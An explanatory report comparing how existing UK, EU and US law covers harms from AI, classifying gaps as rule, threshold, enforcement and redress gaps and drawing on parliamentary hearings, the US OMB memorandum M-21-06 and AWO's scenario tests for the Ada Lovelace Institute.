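# Which AI Harms Existing Law Covers and Where Gaps Remain: The United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States

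## What it means for existing law to cover an AI harm

Most of the law that applies to artificial intelligence (AI) predates modern AI, but it still binds the people who build and use the technology. A bank that scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model must obey equality law, and a doctor who relies on diagnostic software still owes her patients reasonable care. Over the past few years, regulators, parliamentary committees, judges and practising lawyers in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States have reviewed existing laws to identify which AI harms those laws cover and which they miss, an exercise known as a gap analysis. They have reached different and sometimes contradictory conclusions, even about the same country.

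British ministers argue that existing law already covers AI. "AI is already regulated in the UK," Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told Parliament in November 2025, as quoted in *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of the country's regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing, records the AI minister Kanishka Narayan saying that a firm's duties and liabilities are the same whether it uses AI or linear regression, an old statistical method. The government therefore wants to regulate most AI at the point of use, a minister told the Lords in June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records. In practice, this places most of the regulatory burden on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in a product, service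 or workplace, and less on the developers who build it.

Few critics deny that general laws apply to AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the same committee that AI is regulated "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reported. Three peers in the June debate differed on whether new rules are needed, and all three could be right about different harms. Lord Young of Acton argued that new rules would favour big firms that can afford compliance departments, but Lord Holmes of Richmond had opened the debate with the example of young people whom software rejects for jobs without their knowing it. Lord Black of Brentwood thought that some of the necessary law was already on the statute book and that the government should start by enforcing it.

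### The law in play

Liability law, chiefly contract, negligence and product liability, decides who must pay compensation for a loss. If a badly built wall falls on a neighbour's car, the builder pays for the car. Consumer law protects people who buy or use goods and services, so a shop may not invent a "was £200" price to make a £100 coat look like a bargain. Sectoral law governs one field and usually has its own regulator. A drug company, for example, needs a licence before it sells a new medicine. Cross-cutting law, such as data protection and equality law, applies across fields, so an employer who rejects anyone with a foreign surname breaks equality law in any industry. Criminal law punishes offences such as fraud, which includes sending a forged invoice even if a chatbot drafted it.

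One product can fall under several areas of law at once. According to *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm CMS, an employer using AI to manage staff has to consider discrimination, unfair dismissal, health and safety, and data protection.

Negligence is a main basis for liability when no contract settles who pays. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling below a reasonable standard, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind of loss the law recognises. A cyclist hit by a driver who was texting can usually prove all four easily. With AI, causation is often the hard part to prove. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, warns that an AI system's reasoning may be opaque and its behaviour difficult to reconstruct.

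Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone burned by an exploding kettle needs to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect injured her. The maker is liable even if it was careful, although a narrow defence exists for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, so a delivery company is liable when its driver carelessly runs someone over on his round. The Chambers guide questions whether this doctrine suits AI, because an AI system has no legal personality and so there is no other person whose wrong the company could be liable for. The guide prefers a non-delegable duty, which a company keeps even when it hands the task to someone or something else.

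Most serious crimes also require a mental element: the accused must have known, intended or recklessly risked something. Taking the wrong umbrella by mistake is not theft. English criminal law treats AI as a tool, so prosecutors look for the mental element in the person who deployed or controlled it. If a system does something that no person intended or foresaw, there may be no one to convict.

Nearly all of this applies after somebody has suffered a loss. Preventive rules apply earlier, through licences, tests, inspections or bans. The prospect of paying damages deters carelessness only if victims are likely to sue and the defendant could afford to pay, and neither may be true in a catastrophe. When Baroness Chakrabarti suggested to Narayan that Britain has no approval regime for AI like the one for medicines, he answered that most of the relevant regulators check compliance after release.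 His one example of a condition that applies before release was data protection law's rules on automated decisions. He also pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, but it depends on developers' cooperation.

That distinction clears up one apparent contradiction. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior lawyers, concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Four months later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Only one of the ten concerns liability and redress, which the taskforce had examined. Most of the others concern prevention, such as the lack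 of any statutory power to examine a model or halt its release.

### Four kinds of gap

Suppose a nurse applies online for an £8,000 loan to repair her roof, and the lender's AI mistakenly refuses her within seconds. She earns enough to repay the loan, but the model treats her night-shift pay, which varies from month to month, as a sign of unstable income. She borrows from a more expensive lender and pays £900 more in interest.

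She may have run into a rule gap, where no legal duty covers the conduct or the kind of loss. English law gives nobody a general right to credit, she had no loan contract with the first lender, and courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss between strangers. If the lender's records about her were accurate and the model assessed them badly, she would struggle to identify a duty that requires the lender to compensate her for the £900. People turned down through the same mistake by a human loan officer also go uncompensated, so anyone who wants a new rule for AI has to explain why it is needed. The best reason is probably scale, since one flawed model can turn away thousands of nurses before anybody notices.

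A threshold gap arises when a rule applies only to cases that meet a definition and the AI system falls just outside it. UK data protection law gives people safeguards when software alone takes a significant decision about them. Chambers lists these as transparency, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest the result. If the lender has a clerk glance at each refusal before confirming it, and that glance counts as meaningful human involvement, software did not take the decision alone and the nurse loses those safeguards.

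Britain has had real gaps in coverage. Narayan told the human rights committee that the Online Safety Act 2023 covered services where users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites, but not a chatbot that neither connects users nor searches the live web. Deepfakes exposed another gap, because older offences of sharing intimate images were written for real images. Parliament rewrote the definition, and since February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent.

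An enforcement gap opens when a rule plainly applies but no regulator has the remit, powers or resources to act on it. Suppose the lender's model also lowers applicants' scores for career breaks, and so refuses more women returning from maternity leave. The Equality Act 2010 covers this, unless the lender can justify the practice, but someone still has to examine the model to detect it. Computer Weekly reported from a February 2026 hearing that at least 13 UK regulators have remits touching AI and none specialises in it. The need for more money and closer cooperation was also discussed at the hearing.

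The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises lenders, had taken no enforcement action over AI by early 2026, according to Bird & Bird, and its chief executive has said it will pursue only "egregious failures". The lack of action could mean that firms are behaving well or that the law is not being enforced. Weak enforcement is an old problem. Narayan (2026) acknowledged in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the inspectorate it set up in 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

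The last gap is the redress gap, where the victim has a right to compensation but cannot discover the harm, prove it or afford to claim. The nurse's refusal email reads "you did not meet our criteria", so even if the lender broke the law, she doesn't know that a model refused her, let alone why. To claim £900, she would need the lender's records and probably an expert witness. The example is realistic. When the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, audited AI recruitment tools, it found some that filtered candidates by gender or ethnicity, which the software had inferred without the candidates' knowledge. The firms accepted all of its roughly 300 recommendations, which should help future applicants but not people already rejected.

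A single case can involve several gaps that need different fixes. A new AI statute will not help the nurse if her main problem is an understaffed regulator, and more funding for the regulator will not help her if no legal duty covers her loss.

### Who relies on what, at the end of 2026

Of the three jurisdictions, the UK relies most on general law. It has no overall AI statute, and existing regulators apply five non-binding principles, including fairness and safety, in their own fields. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but no bill has followed. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November 2026 that international agreement should come before further national legislation, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is no timetable for an AI bill.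 Parliament has made narrower changes instead. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes new powers for ministers to bring AI services, including chatbots, under online safety rules, with a progress report due by 31 December unless draft regulations come first. By contrast, RPC's *Part 1* reports that a bill announced in May would let regulators temporarily relax existing rules so that firms can test new products.

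The European Union has written the most law specifically for AI. Its AI Act bans a few practices outright, sets duties for "high-risk" uses and adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. These rules take effect in stages and are subject to periodic review. Scoring people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, so in the EU the nurse's lender would have AI-specific duties as well as those under data protection and equality law. The Act mostly doesn't cover compensation, for which Europeans rely on national courts and a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

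In the United States, the federal government relies mainly on statutes that Congress passed long before modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including software. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision, which would give an American nurse a much better start than a bare refusal. AI-specific measures tend to be narrower or to come from the president. In early June 2026, an executive order set up a federal review of powerful new models before release. Two days later, speakers in the House of Lords disagreed about whether the review was compulsory, according to the record on Parallel Parliament.

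In the United States, compensation for harm is mostly a matter of state law. State judges decide most negligence and product claims, and state attorneys general enforce their states' laws against deceptive trade practices. State legislatures have also been more willing than Congress to regulate AI. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on discrimination by AI in decisions such as lending and hiring, then postponed it before it took effect. In 2025, California required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Americans' protection therefore depends a good deal on which state they live in. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

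### What counts as evidence

Regulators' reports are good evidence of whether a regulator thinks its powers cover AI, though most regulators are reluctant to report that theirs don't. Scenario tests start from an invented harm, like the nurse's, and work through the law to see where it fails. One version asks the same five questions about every scenario. These tests can reveal a gap before it affects anyone, but the result depends on who chose the scenarios.

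Expert legal statements predict what a court would probably decide. The main British one, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, comes from a drafting team of six that consulted a wider group of academics and lawyers. It does not bind courts and covers only unintentional harm, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out. A court ruling does establish the law, but only in a dispute that someone could afford to bring and chose not to settle, so rulings are a poor guide to gaps in redress.

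Official reviews can look at how the law works for the people it is meant to protect. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions for *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), in which it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Its witnesses were people with something to say about AI and rights, so their evidence should be used with some caution in judging how common the harms are. A new statute is evidence that legislators believed something was missing, but they may have been wrong or have wanted to be seen to act. Incidents show that a harm is real and whether anyone was held to account, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

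Nobody in the British government seems to have studied the gaps across AI as a whole. MPs asked for a regulatory gap analysis for AI in 2023. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan in February 2026 whether it was finished, he said he had not seen any single study of the gaps across AI, and he could not tell her whether regulators outside his own department had looked for their own gaps.

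## What British and US federal regulators say about their own powers

On 17 November 2020, the US government ordered a review of what every regulator can do about AI, the study that Narayan could not point to in February 2026. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and rules, sent memorandum M-21-06 to the heads of all departments and agencies. The memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2020), set out how agencies should approach AI in the private sector and required each agency with regulatory powers to send back a plan listing its legal authority over the technology.

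### An inventory that few agencies filled in

Vought worried more about too much regulation than too little. He told agencies to avoid action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. They also had to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. The rules should presumably allow a program that misses some tumours on scans, for example, if it misses fewer than radiologists do. An agency that found its existing regulations sufficient could do nothing more, publish guidance, or waive a rule so that a firm could run a pilot.

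He wrote that the wider legal environment already applied to AI, but conceded that the way existing law assigned responsibility and liability for an AI system's decisions "could be unclear in some instances". Agencies could weigh the costs and benefits of clarifying this, as far as their own statutes allowed. He limited the exercise to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialised tasks, so agencies that replied in 2021 had no reason to consider general-purpose models like the ones behind today's chatbots.

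The instructions for the plans were even narrower. According to StratML, which republishes government plans in a machine-readable format, each agency had to identify the statutory authorities "specifically governing" its regulation of AI applications and any AI-related information it collected from regulated firms. OMB also asked which existing rules outsiders regarded as barriers to AI, but not which harms the agencies lacked the power to prevent.

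The word "specifically" invited short answers, because Congress wrote most of the statutes that apply to AI without AI in mind. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company whose chatbot cheats customers, but it would do so under a law from 1914. An agency's lawyers could read the question literally, find no statute about AI and truthfully report that they had nothing to list, even if the agency's general powers covered many AI products.

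The Department of Energy's complete public reply, *M-21-06* (2021), amounts to one sentence stating that the department "has no information in response". The department mostly funds research and runs laboratories, so it may have had little to report, though it also sets efficiency standards for household appliances. Outsiders cannot tell whether its staff found no relevant powers or did not look for any.

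By late 2022, only five of the 41 agencies probably required to produce a plan had published one. Others may have sent theirs to OMB privately, which an outside count would miss.

The Department of Health and Human Services published the fullest plan. It had more to report than most because it includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many software products that count as medical devices before they can be sold. This authority covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded from that definition some software that advises doctors, provided that the doctor can check the basis for the advice.

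Carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the federal vehicle-safety regulator can order a recall once it finds a defect. Both agencies could truthfully tell OMB that they had authority over AI, but only the FDA can routinely keep a dangerous product off the market until its maker has shown that it works.

Timing may explain some of the silence. OMB sent the memorandum two weeks after President Trump lost the 2020 election, and the plans were due in May 2021, when a new president had other priorities. Agencies responded better when OMB later asked how they would govern their own use of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, 55 agencies published either a compliance plan or a written determination. Nineteen of the 24 largest departments and agencies met the deadline,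 and the other five followed within weeks, though the plans varied considerably in how detailed they were. By then agencies had chief AI officers to do the work. The task was also easier because officials were describing software they controlled, whereas M-21-06 required them to identify their statutory powers over other people's software.

The inventory of legal powers was still incomplete in June 2024. *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI* (2024), from the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, proposed finishing it. The paper also proposed that agencies assess whether private companies' use of AI could undermine the agencies' policies and programmes, and plan how to use the powers they found. That assessment would come closer to a gap analysis than anything in M-21-06, because an agency would have to start from the damage and then look for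 a law that deals with it.

### Claims of reach, and a change of president

In April 2023, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's civil rights division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices discrimination at work, issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems. They said their existing powers applied to such systems just as they applied to other practices. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

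The agencies could point to actions they had already taken. The consumer bureau had told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving refused applicants specific reasons. The Justice Department had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act covers software that screens tenants. These examples make the statement better evidence than a list of powers would be, because an agency that tries to use a power soon learns how far it goes. But they all come from discrimination and consumer protection, so they support no conclusion about other harms, such as an AI system helping someone break into a hospital's computers. The agencies also acknowledged that many automated systems work in ways that outsiders, and sometimes even developers, cannot see, which makes it hard to know whether the systems are fair.

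The federal position changed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The employment commission removed its AI guidance from its website. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law, which can make a seemingly neutral practice unlawful if it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. This was probably the most useful part of discrimination law for AI. A lender whose model marks down career breaks may not intend to exclude mothers, so a claim that requires proof of intent would usually fail.

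The order repealed no statute, and rejected job applicants can still bring their own cases. Khan's remark therefore remained correct as a statement of law, even as federal agencies stepped back from enforcing part of that law. An inventory of legal authorities would not show a deliberate enforcement gap like this one, because the authorities themselves do not change.

In September 2025 the White House's science office asked the public to list federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI. It was particularly interested in rules that assume a human does the work. Removing such a rule can leave a gap in the law. For example, a regulation that requires a pharmacist to check every prescription is a barrier for a company with an automated dispensary, but if the rule is removed, a patient who gets the wrong dose from the machine may find that nobody had a duty to check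 it. Firms can easily name the rules that cost them money, but people harmed because a rule is missing have no rule to cite.

In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a gap in the oversight of AI in financial services. Bank regulators could examine the technology companies that supply banks, but the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, had no such power over their suppliers. A small credit union that buys a lending model may know very little about how it works, and its regulator could not examine the company that supplied it. The regulator agreed with the auditors and had been asking Congress for the power for years.

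### Five principles without a statute

The British government also relied on existing regulators but gave them five non-binding principles as common guidance. The principles come from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a 2023 policy paper by the then Conservative government. Local Government Lawyer lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

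If a lender's model is unfair but breaks no financial, equality or data protection rule, the Financial Conduct Authority cannot fine the lender for breaching the fairness principle. The nurse with the leaking roof needs contestability and redress, but the principle of that name gives her no claim she could take to court.

In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their approach to AI by the end of April, including the risks in their own fields and the skills they had to deal with them. The regulators did so, which puts the British exercise ahead of the American one. Some also criticised the new principles. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain, said that they "lacked sufficient emphasis on equality and human rights", Local Government Lawyer reported. It added that it would need more money to apply the principles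 and that the government had given it none, but it agreed to work with them.

A regulator's strategy statement is a poor guide to which powers it lacks, because the regulator writes it partly to show that it is ready. In *Governance of AI* (2024), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that powers, coordination and resources would decide whether regulators could cope with AI. The government had already confirmed that it would analyse whether regulators needed new powers, and the committee wanted the next government to prioritise finishing that analysis.

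A Labour government took office that July. In the February 2026 transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Narayan defended its record by saying that it works from harms. He said that ministers listen to the public and to campaign groups, that most regulatory regimes are reviewed regularly, and that the government legislates when it finds a harm the law does not cover, as it did with chatbots. He said that one reason for moving quickly on chatbots was the testimony of bereaved parents, although their children had come to harm elsewhere online. This method suits harms that people can see and talk about, but it is much less likely to pick up the nurse's problem, because she does not know that a model refused her.

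### Three regulators under questioning

On 4 February 2026, three weeks before Narayan's appearance, the same committee questioned three regulators about their powers. The witnesses were Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC. Lord Alton of Liverpool, who chaired the session, asked what each of them could regulate and whether any AI harms fell outside their powers.

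Malcolm said that data protection law covers personal data wherever it is used, from training a model to running a health app on a phone. He was confident that the ICO had the powers it needed "to the extent that those harms relate to the processing of personal data", according to the transcript published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights. That condition is a significant limit, because the ICO's powers don't cover harms unrelated to the handling of personal data, such as a kitchen fire caused by a chatbot's bad wiring advice.

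Breeze said he could not immediately think of anything that all three left unregulated, although Ofcom had met "edge cases" such as chatbots and image generators. Later in the session the MP Peter Swallow asked him about AI-generated misinformation that does real damage. Breeze replied that Ofcom has no power over such content if it is legal, except where it harms children, and that he knew of no other British organisation that regulates it. The two answers conflict, but there is no reason to think that he was hiding anything. A general question about gaps leads an official to think about his own remit, where he finds rules. Swallow's question started from a specific harm, which appears to lie outside every regulator's remit.

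Parliament left this gap deliberately when it decided that the Online Safety Act would not cover content that is legal but harmful to adults. People who put free speech first would not call it a gap. Some disinformation counts as foreign interference, a crime that platforms have to guard against, but Ofcom must trace the material to a foreign actor or have reasonable grounds to suspect one. A convincing fake video of a bank collapsing, passed on by thousands of people who believe it, would probably not be covered. Breeze added that some platforms act against misinformation anyway, because they operate across borders and the EU's Digital Services Act covers it.

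Stephenson described a different limit. The Human Rights Act binds public bodies and not private companies, so a person whose rights a company infringes has to rely on other laws, such as the Equality Act, which binds employers and service providers. The EHRC has stronger powers to enforce the Equality Act, and she thought they were good enough to deal with biased AI because the commission can demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate. She said the issue for the EHRC was "less about powers" and more about capacity.

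The commission's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its statutory duties. It was the same when Stephenson spoke, although the commission had taken on extra work such as gender pay gap reporting, and a small rise was due the next year. She said the budget had lost 35 per cent of its value over ten years. As an example of the work it funds, she described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He had trouble finding out whom to complain to, and could not have afforded a court case without the commission's support. Other drivers in his position have the same rights, but little chance of using them unless the commission can pay for their cases too.

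She also named fields where the rules themselves might be inadequate. The commission can work with strong regulators in healthcare, but social security has none. When the tax authority used data to find parents who had left the country and were still claiming child benefit, 63 per cent of the people it flagged had not permanently left, she said. Some had flown out and come home by land, through the Republic of Ireland. Police first used live facial recognition in 2016, and the government was only now starting to regulate it. Home Office tests of the algorithm used on the police national database had found false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9 per cent.

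Only one of the three regulators told MPs it was short of money, although all three had an obvious reason to say so. Breeze said Ofcom had the resources to keep up with AI, including about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Ofcom has an estimated 150,000 online services to oversee. Malcolm said the ICO could always do more with more money but worked within its budget.

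The ICO and Ofcom get much of their income from company fees, whereas the EHRC is funded by a government grant, so Stephenson had the most to gain by complaining. But her main figure is easy to check, and a budget frozen through years of inflation is a cut in real terms, whatever her motive. The government had also said it would discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, and she told MPs that it never did so with the EHRC.

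Baroness Chakrabarti then asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product before release. None could. Companies must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of personal data, but the ICO has no veto. It was about to gain other powers, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to compel witnesses and to make a company pay for an independent technical report on its system. Malcolm said that the ICO already had sufficient powers and that the new ones would let it look much deeper into how developers build and test their models.

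Malcolm spoke more openly about where it is unclear how the law applies. People can ask an organisation to delete their personal data, but a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model, so the ICO has to judge whether filters and blocks are an adequate substitute. Organisations must also use no more personal data than they need, yet a model trained on too little data about a minority may produce worse results for its members. He accepted that questions remained about foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products.

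Alex Sobel, an MP, asked who in Britain regulates technology that uses biometric data to infer people's emotions, then immediately asked about AI agents. Malcolm answered only the question about agents. He said that when a chain of companies is involved, it is often hard to see where an automated decision happens, or even whether it happens in Britain.

Ofcom and the ICO coordinate with the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum had recently asked companies for evidence on AI agents, so that the four regulators could collect views on all their rules at once. The EHRC is not a member, although it has worked with the forum on one project about fairness in AI. Breeze thought four members was about right, partly because a bigger group is harder to coordinate. If a lender's model marked down women returning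 from maternity leave, the forum could bring together the lending and data regulators, but not the EHRC, which specialises in discrimination.

### Growth, redress and the gaps that nobody reported

Some critics think that British regulators already have powers they are reluctant to use. Regulators have a legal duty to consider economic growth. Handley Gill, a consultancy, argued in written evidence to Parliament that the government had pushed them towards growth and innovation at the expense of enforcement, and that people could not expect a regulator to act when a company broke the rules. Malcolm told the committee that growth and protection need not conflict, and that the ICO did not hesitate to use its powers where the public needed protecting. Comparing the number of investigations and fines before and after the duty took effect would test the two claims better than a hearing would.

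The duty may soon become stronger. Glitch, a campaign group, complains in its briefing *AI* that this year's King's Speech offered a Regulating for Growth Bill instead of an AI bill. A regulator that has to show how it helps business has one more reason not to publicise harms outside its powers.

Lord Murray of Blidworth asked Narayan, the minister, whether people harmed by AI had sufficient means of redress. Narayan listed the courts, the ICO's complaints process and the reporting system under online safety law, but admitted that some of these worked much better than others. He also worried that automation would help offenders faster than it helped the authorities, and mentioned a new fund to build regulators' AI skills. Murray suggested that the light on the ministerial dashboard was "blinking yellow rather than green". Narayan, who was not responsible for the courts, replied that the government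 needed to watch the question very closely.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights was more critical of regulators' powers than any of the regulators themselves had been. Announcing its final report in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it concluded that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. This is compatible with Malcolm's assurance that the ICO had enough power, because he was talking mainly about intervening when something goes wrong, while the committee wanted to stop some systems before that happened.

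The committee's final report contains 20 formal recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Under these proposals, high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. The government would also ban the use of AI to infer emotions, a practice Sobel, by then the committee's chair, had asked about in February without getting an answer. A new independent regulator would write codes of practice, punish breaches and give the public a single place to raise concerns.

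The existing regulators had been cautious about that last idea. Breeze wanted any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. Stephenson thought the government should first fund existing regulators and help them work together. Both were defending their own institutions, but Stephenson had a point. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and the courier who was locked out of his app would still have needed someone to pay for his case.

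The ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified two months later hardly came up in these self-reports. They include the lack of powers to examine a model or halt its release, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on developers' safety claims and proper protection for whistleblowers. Nearly all concern the companies that build the most capable models, and no British regulator is specifically responsible for those companies. The committee warned that the AI Security Institute, which relies on their cooperation, has no guarantee of seeing a new model before release or hearing about an incident. Breeze came closest to raising these gaps in February, when he said that Ofcom found the institute helpful because Ofcom had no powers of its own over that "upstream layer". Ministers could therefore miss most of the ten even if they asked all 13 or more regulators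 with AI remits to list what they cannot do.

The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply to the human rights committee. On 1 December, the Open Rights Group published its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners complained to the prime minister that no reply had appeared.

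## Testing the law against scenarios and lists of risks

Like the MP Peter Swallow when he questioned Ofcom, the law firm AWO starts with a specific harm. Its lawyers invent a realistic case in which an AI system hurts somebody, then check whether the law would have prevented the harm or would make up for it afterwards. They have done this twice for the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose Michael Birtwistle told MPs that Britain regulates AI badly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead have an AI model read more than a thousand documents about AI governance and record which risks each one addresses.

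### Five questions about one person's harm

AWO asks the same five questions every time. Does the law require the decision-maker to consider anything before using the system? Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm by enforcing those requirements? Could the affected person find out about the harm and prove it? Does she have a legal right to redress? Could she realistically use that right? A bad answer to the first or fourth question usually points to a rule gap or a threshold gap, to the second an enforcement gap, and to the third or fifth a redress gap. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at the firm, explained in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that people need rules, strong regulators and rights to redress, but also "realistic avenues for those rights to be enforced".

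In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute hired AWO to test the government's plan to leave AI to existing regulators. The lawyers examined three cases of unintended harm. In the first, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In the second, a lender uses it to analyse biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or a voice) as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions advises benefits applicants through a chatbot. All fifteen grades appear in the institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023).

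| Question | Workplace shift tool | Biometric mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the decision-maker consider legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and evidence the harm? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
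| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

AWO graded all three people's right to redress as medium or good, but their chance of finding out about the harm and proving it is low to medium at best.

The mortgage applicant has the best protection on paper but still runs into this problem. Equality law, data protection law and the Financial Conduct Authority's rules all bind the lender, and AWO doubted that the lender could lawfully use the tool as described. The authority covers one industry, has strong powers and can receive "super-complaints", which let consumer bodies raise a problem that affects many customers at once. The applicant can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. But she probably couldn't uncover the logic of the model behind her refusal, even by using her data protection rights.

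The nurse with the leaking roof could also go to the ombudsman if something made her suspect a mistake. AWO's "medium" rating for the regulator looks a little generous, since the Financial Conduct Authority had taken no enforcement action over AI more than two years later.

The shift worker has a slightly better chance of noticing the harm, because employment law entitles her to statements of pay, but she may then struggle to bring a claim. If the software discriminates against her, or she loses her job, she may be able to go to an employment tribunal, depending on her employment status and on whether she has a protected characteristic such as sex or race. If it only gives her worse hours, she has almost no claim. The Uber Eats courier whom facial recognition locked out of his app could allege race discrimination, but a white colleague locked out by an ordinary software fault would probably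 have had a much weaker case.

Almost nothing protects the benefits applicant before harm occurs. AWO thought data protection law would probably allow the chatbot. Guidance on public bodies' use of AI doesn't bind them, and nobody monitors whether they follow it. The only likely enforcer is the ICO, which takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. Afterwards, she can appeal against a benefits decision or use the DWP's voluntary scheme for people it has treated badly, and if that fails she can go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The scheme may not cover knock-on losses, such as the rent arrears of someone who waited months for money. Someone who doesn't apply because of what the chatbot told her has no decision to appeal against.

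Both "practical" grades come from free complaints schemes backed by an ombudsman. The institute proposed piloting an AI ombudsman for fields without an ombudsman, such as most of employment. That would help more with the fifth question than the third, though an ombudsman who received many similar complaints about one employer's software might notice a pattern that no single worker could see.

### The bill that AWO assumed

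AWO's 2023 grades assumed that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which the Conservative government had revised that March. The bill lapsed when Rishi Sunak called the 2024 general election, so the grades describe a law that never took effect.

The bill would have made two changes that affected the grades. Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation then banned decisions made by software alone if they had legal or similarly significant effects, with a few exceptions. The bill would have lifted the ban for many such decisions and required safeguards instead, such as a way to contest the result. It would also have removed some of the paperwork that makes organisations think ahead, by exempting most of them from the full set of accountability duties unless their use of personal data was high-risk.

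Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the first change and dropped most of the second. Organisations can now let software take significant decisions alone in many more cases, if they offer the safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely on specially protected data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Biometric data counts as specially protected only when someone uses it to identify a person. A lender that scans an applicant's face to check who she is would be handling specially protected data, but one that scans it to guess whether she will repay might not be, even though the second practice is much more alarming.

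Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the Act would probably make it harder for people to get redress as more organisations automate their decisions. He may be right, but most of the 2023 grades would probably be about the same today, because AWO had already assumed looser rules on automated decisions. One or two might improve. Organisations still have duties that the bill would have cut, which helps on the first question, and the ICO's new powers to compel witnesses and order technical reports could help on the second if it uses them.

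### Four assistants

The institute and AWO repeated the exercise in December 2025 with *The Regulation of Delegation*, a report on what they call Advanced AI Assistants. *Advanced AI Assistants*, by the law firm Wiggin, quotes their definition, which covers apps built on foundation models that hold fluid conversations, can adapt closely to the user, and play a human-like role in the user's life. According to AWO, Lawrence-Archer and his colleague Lucie Audibert did the legal analysis.

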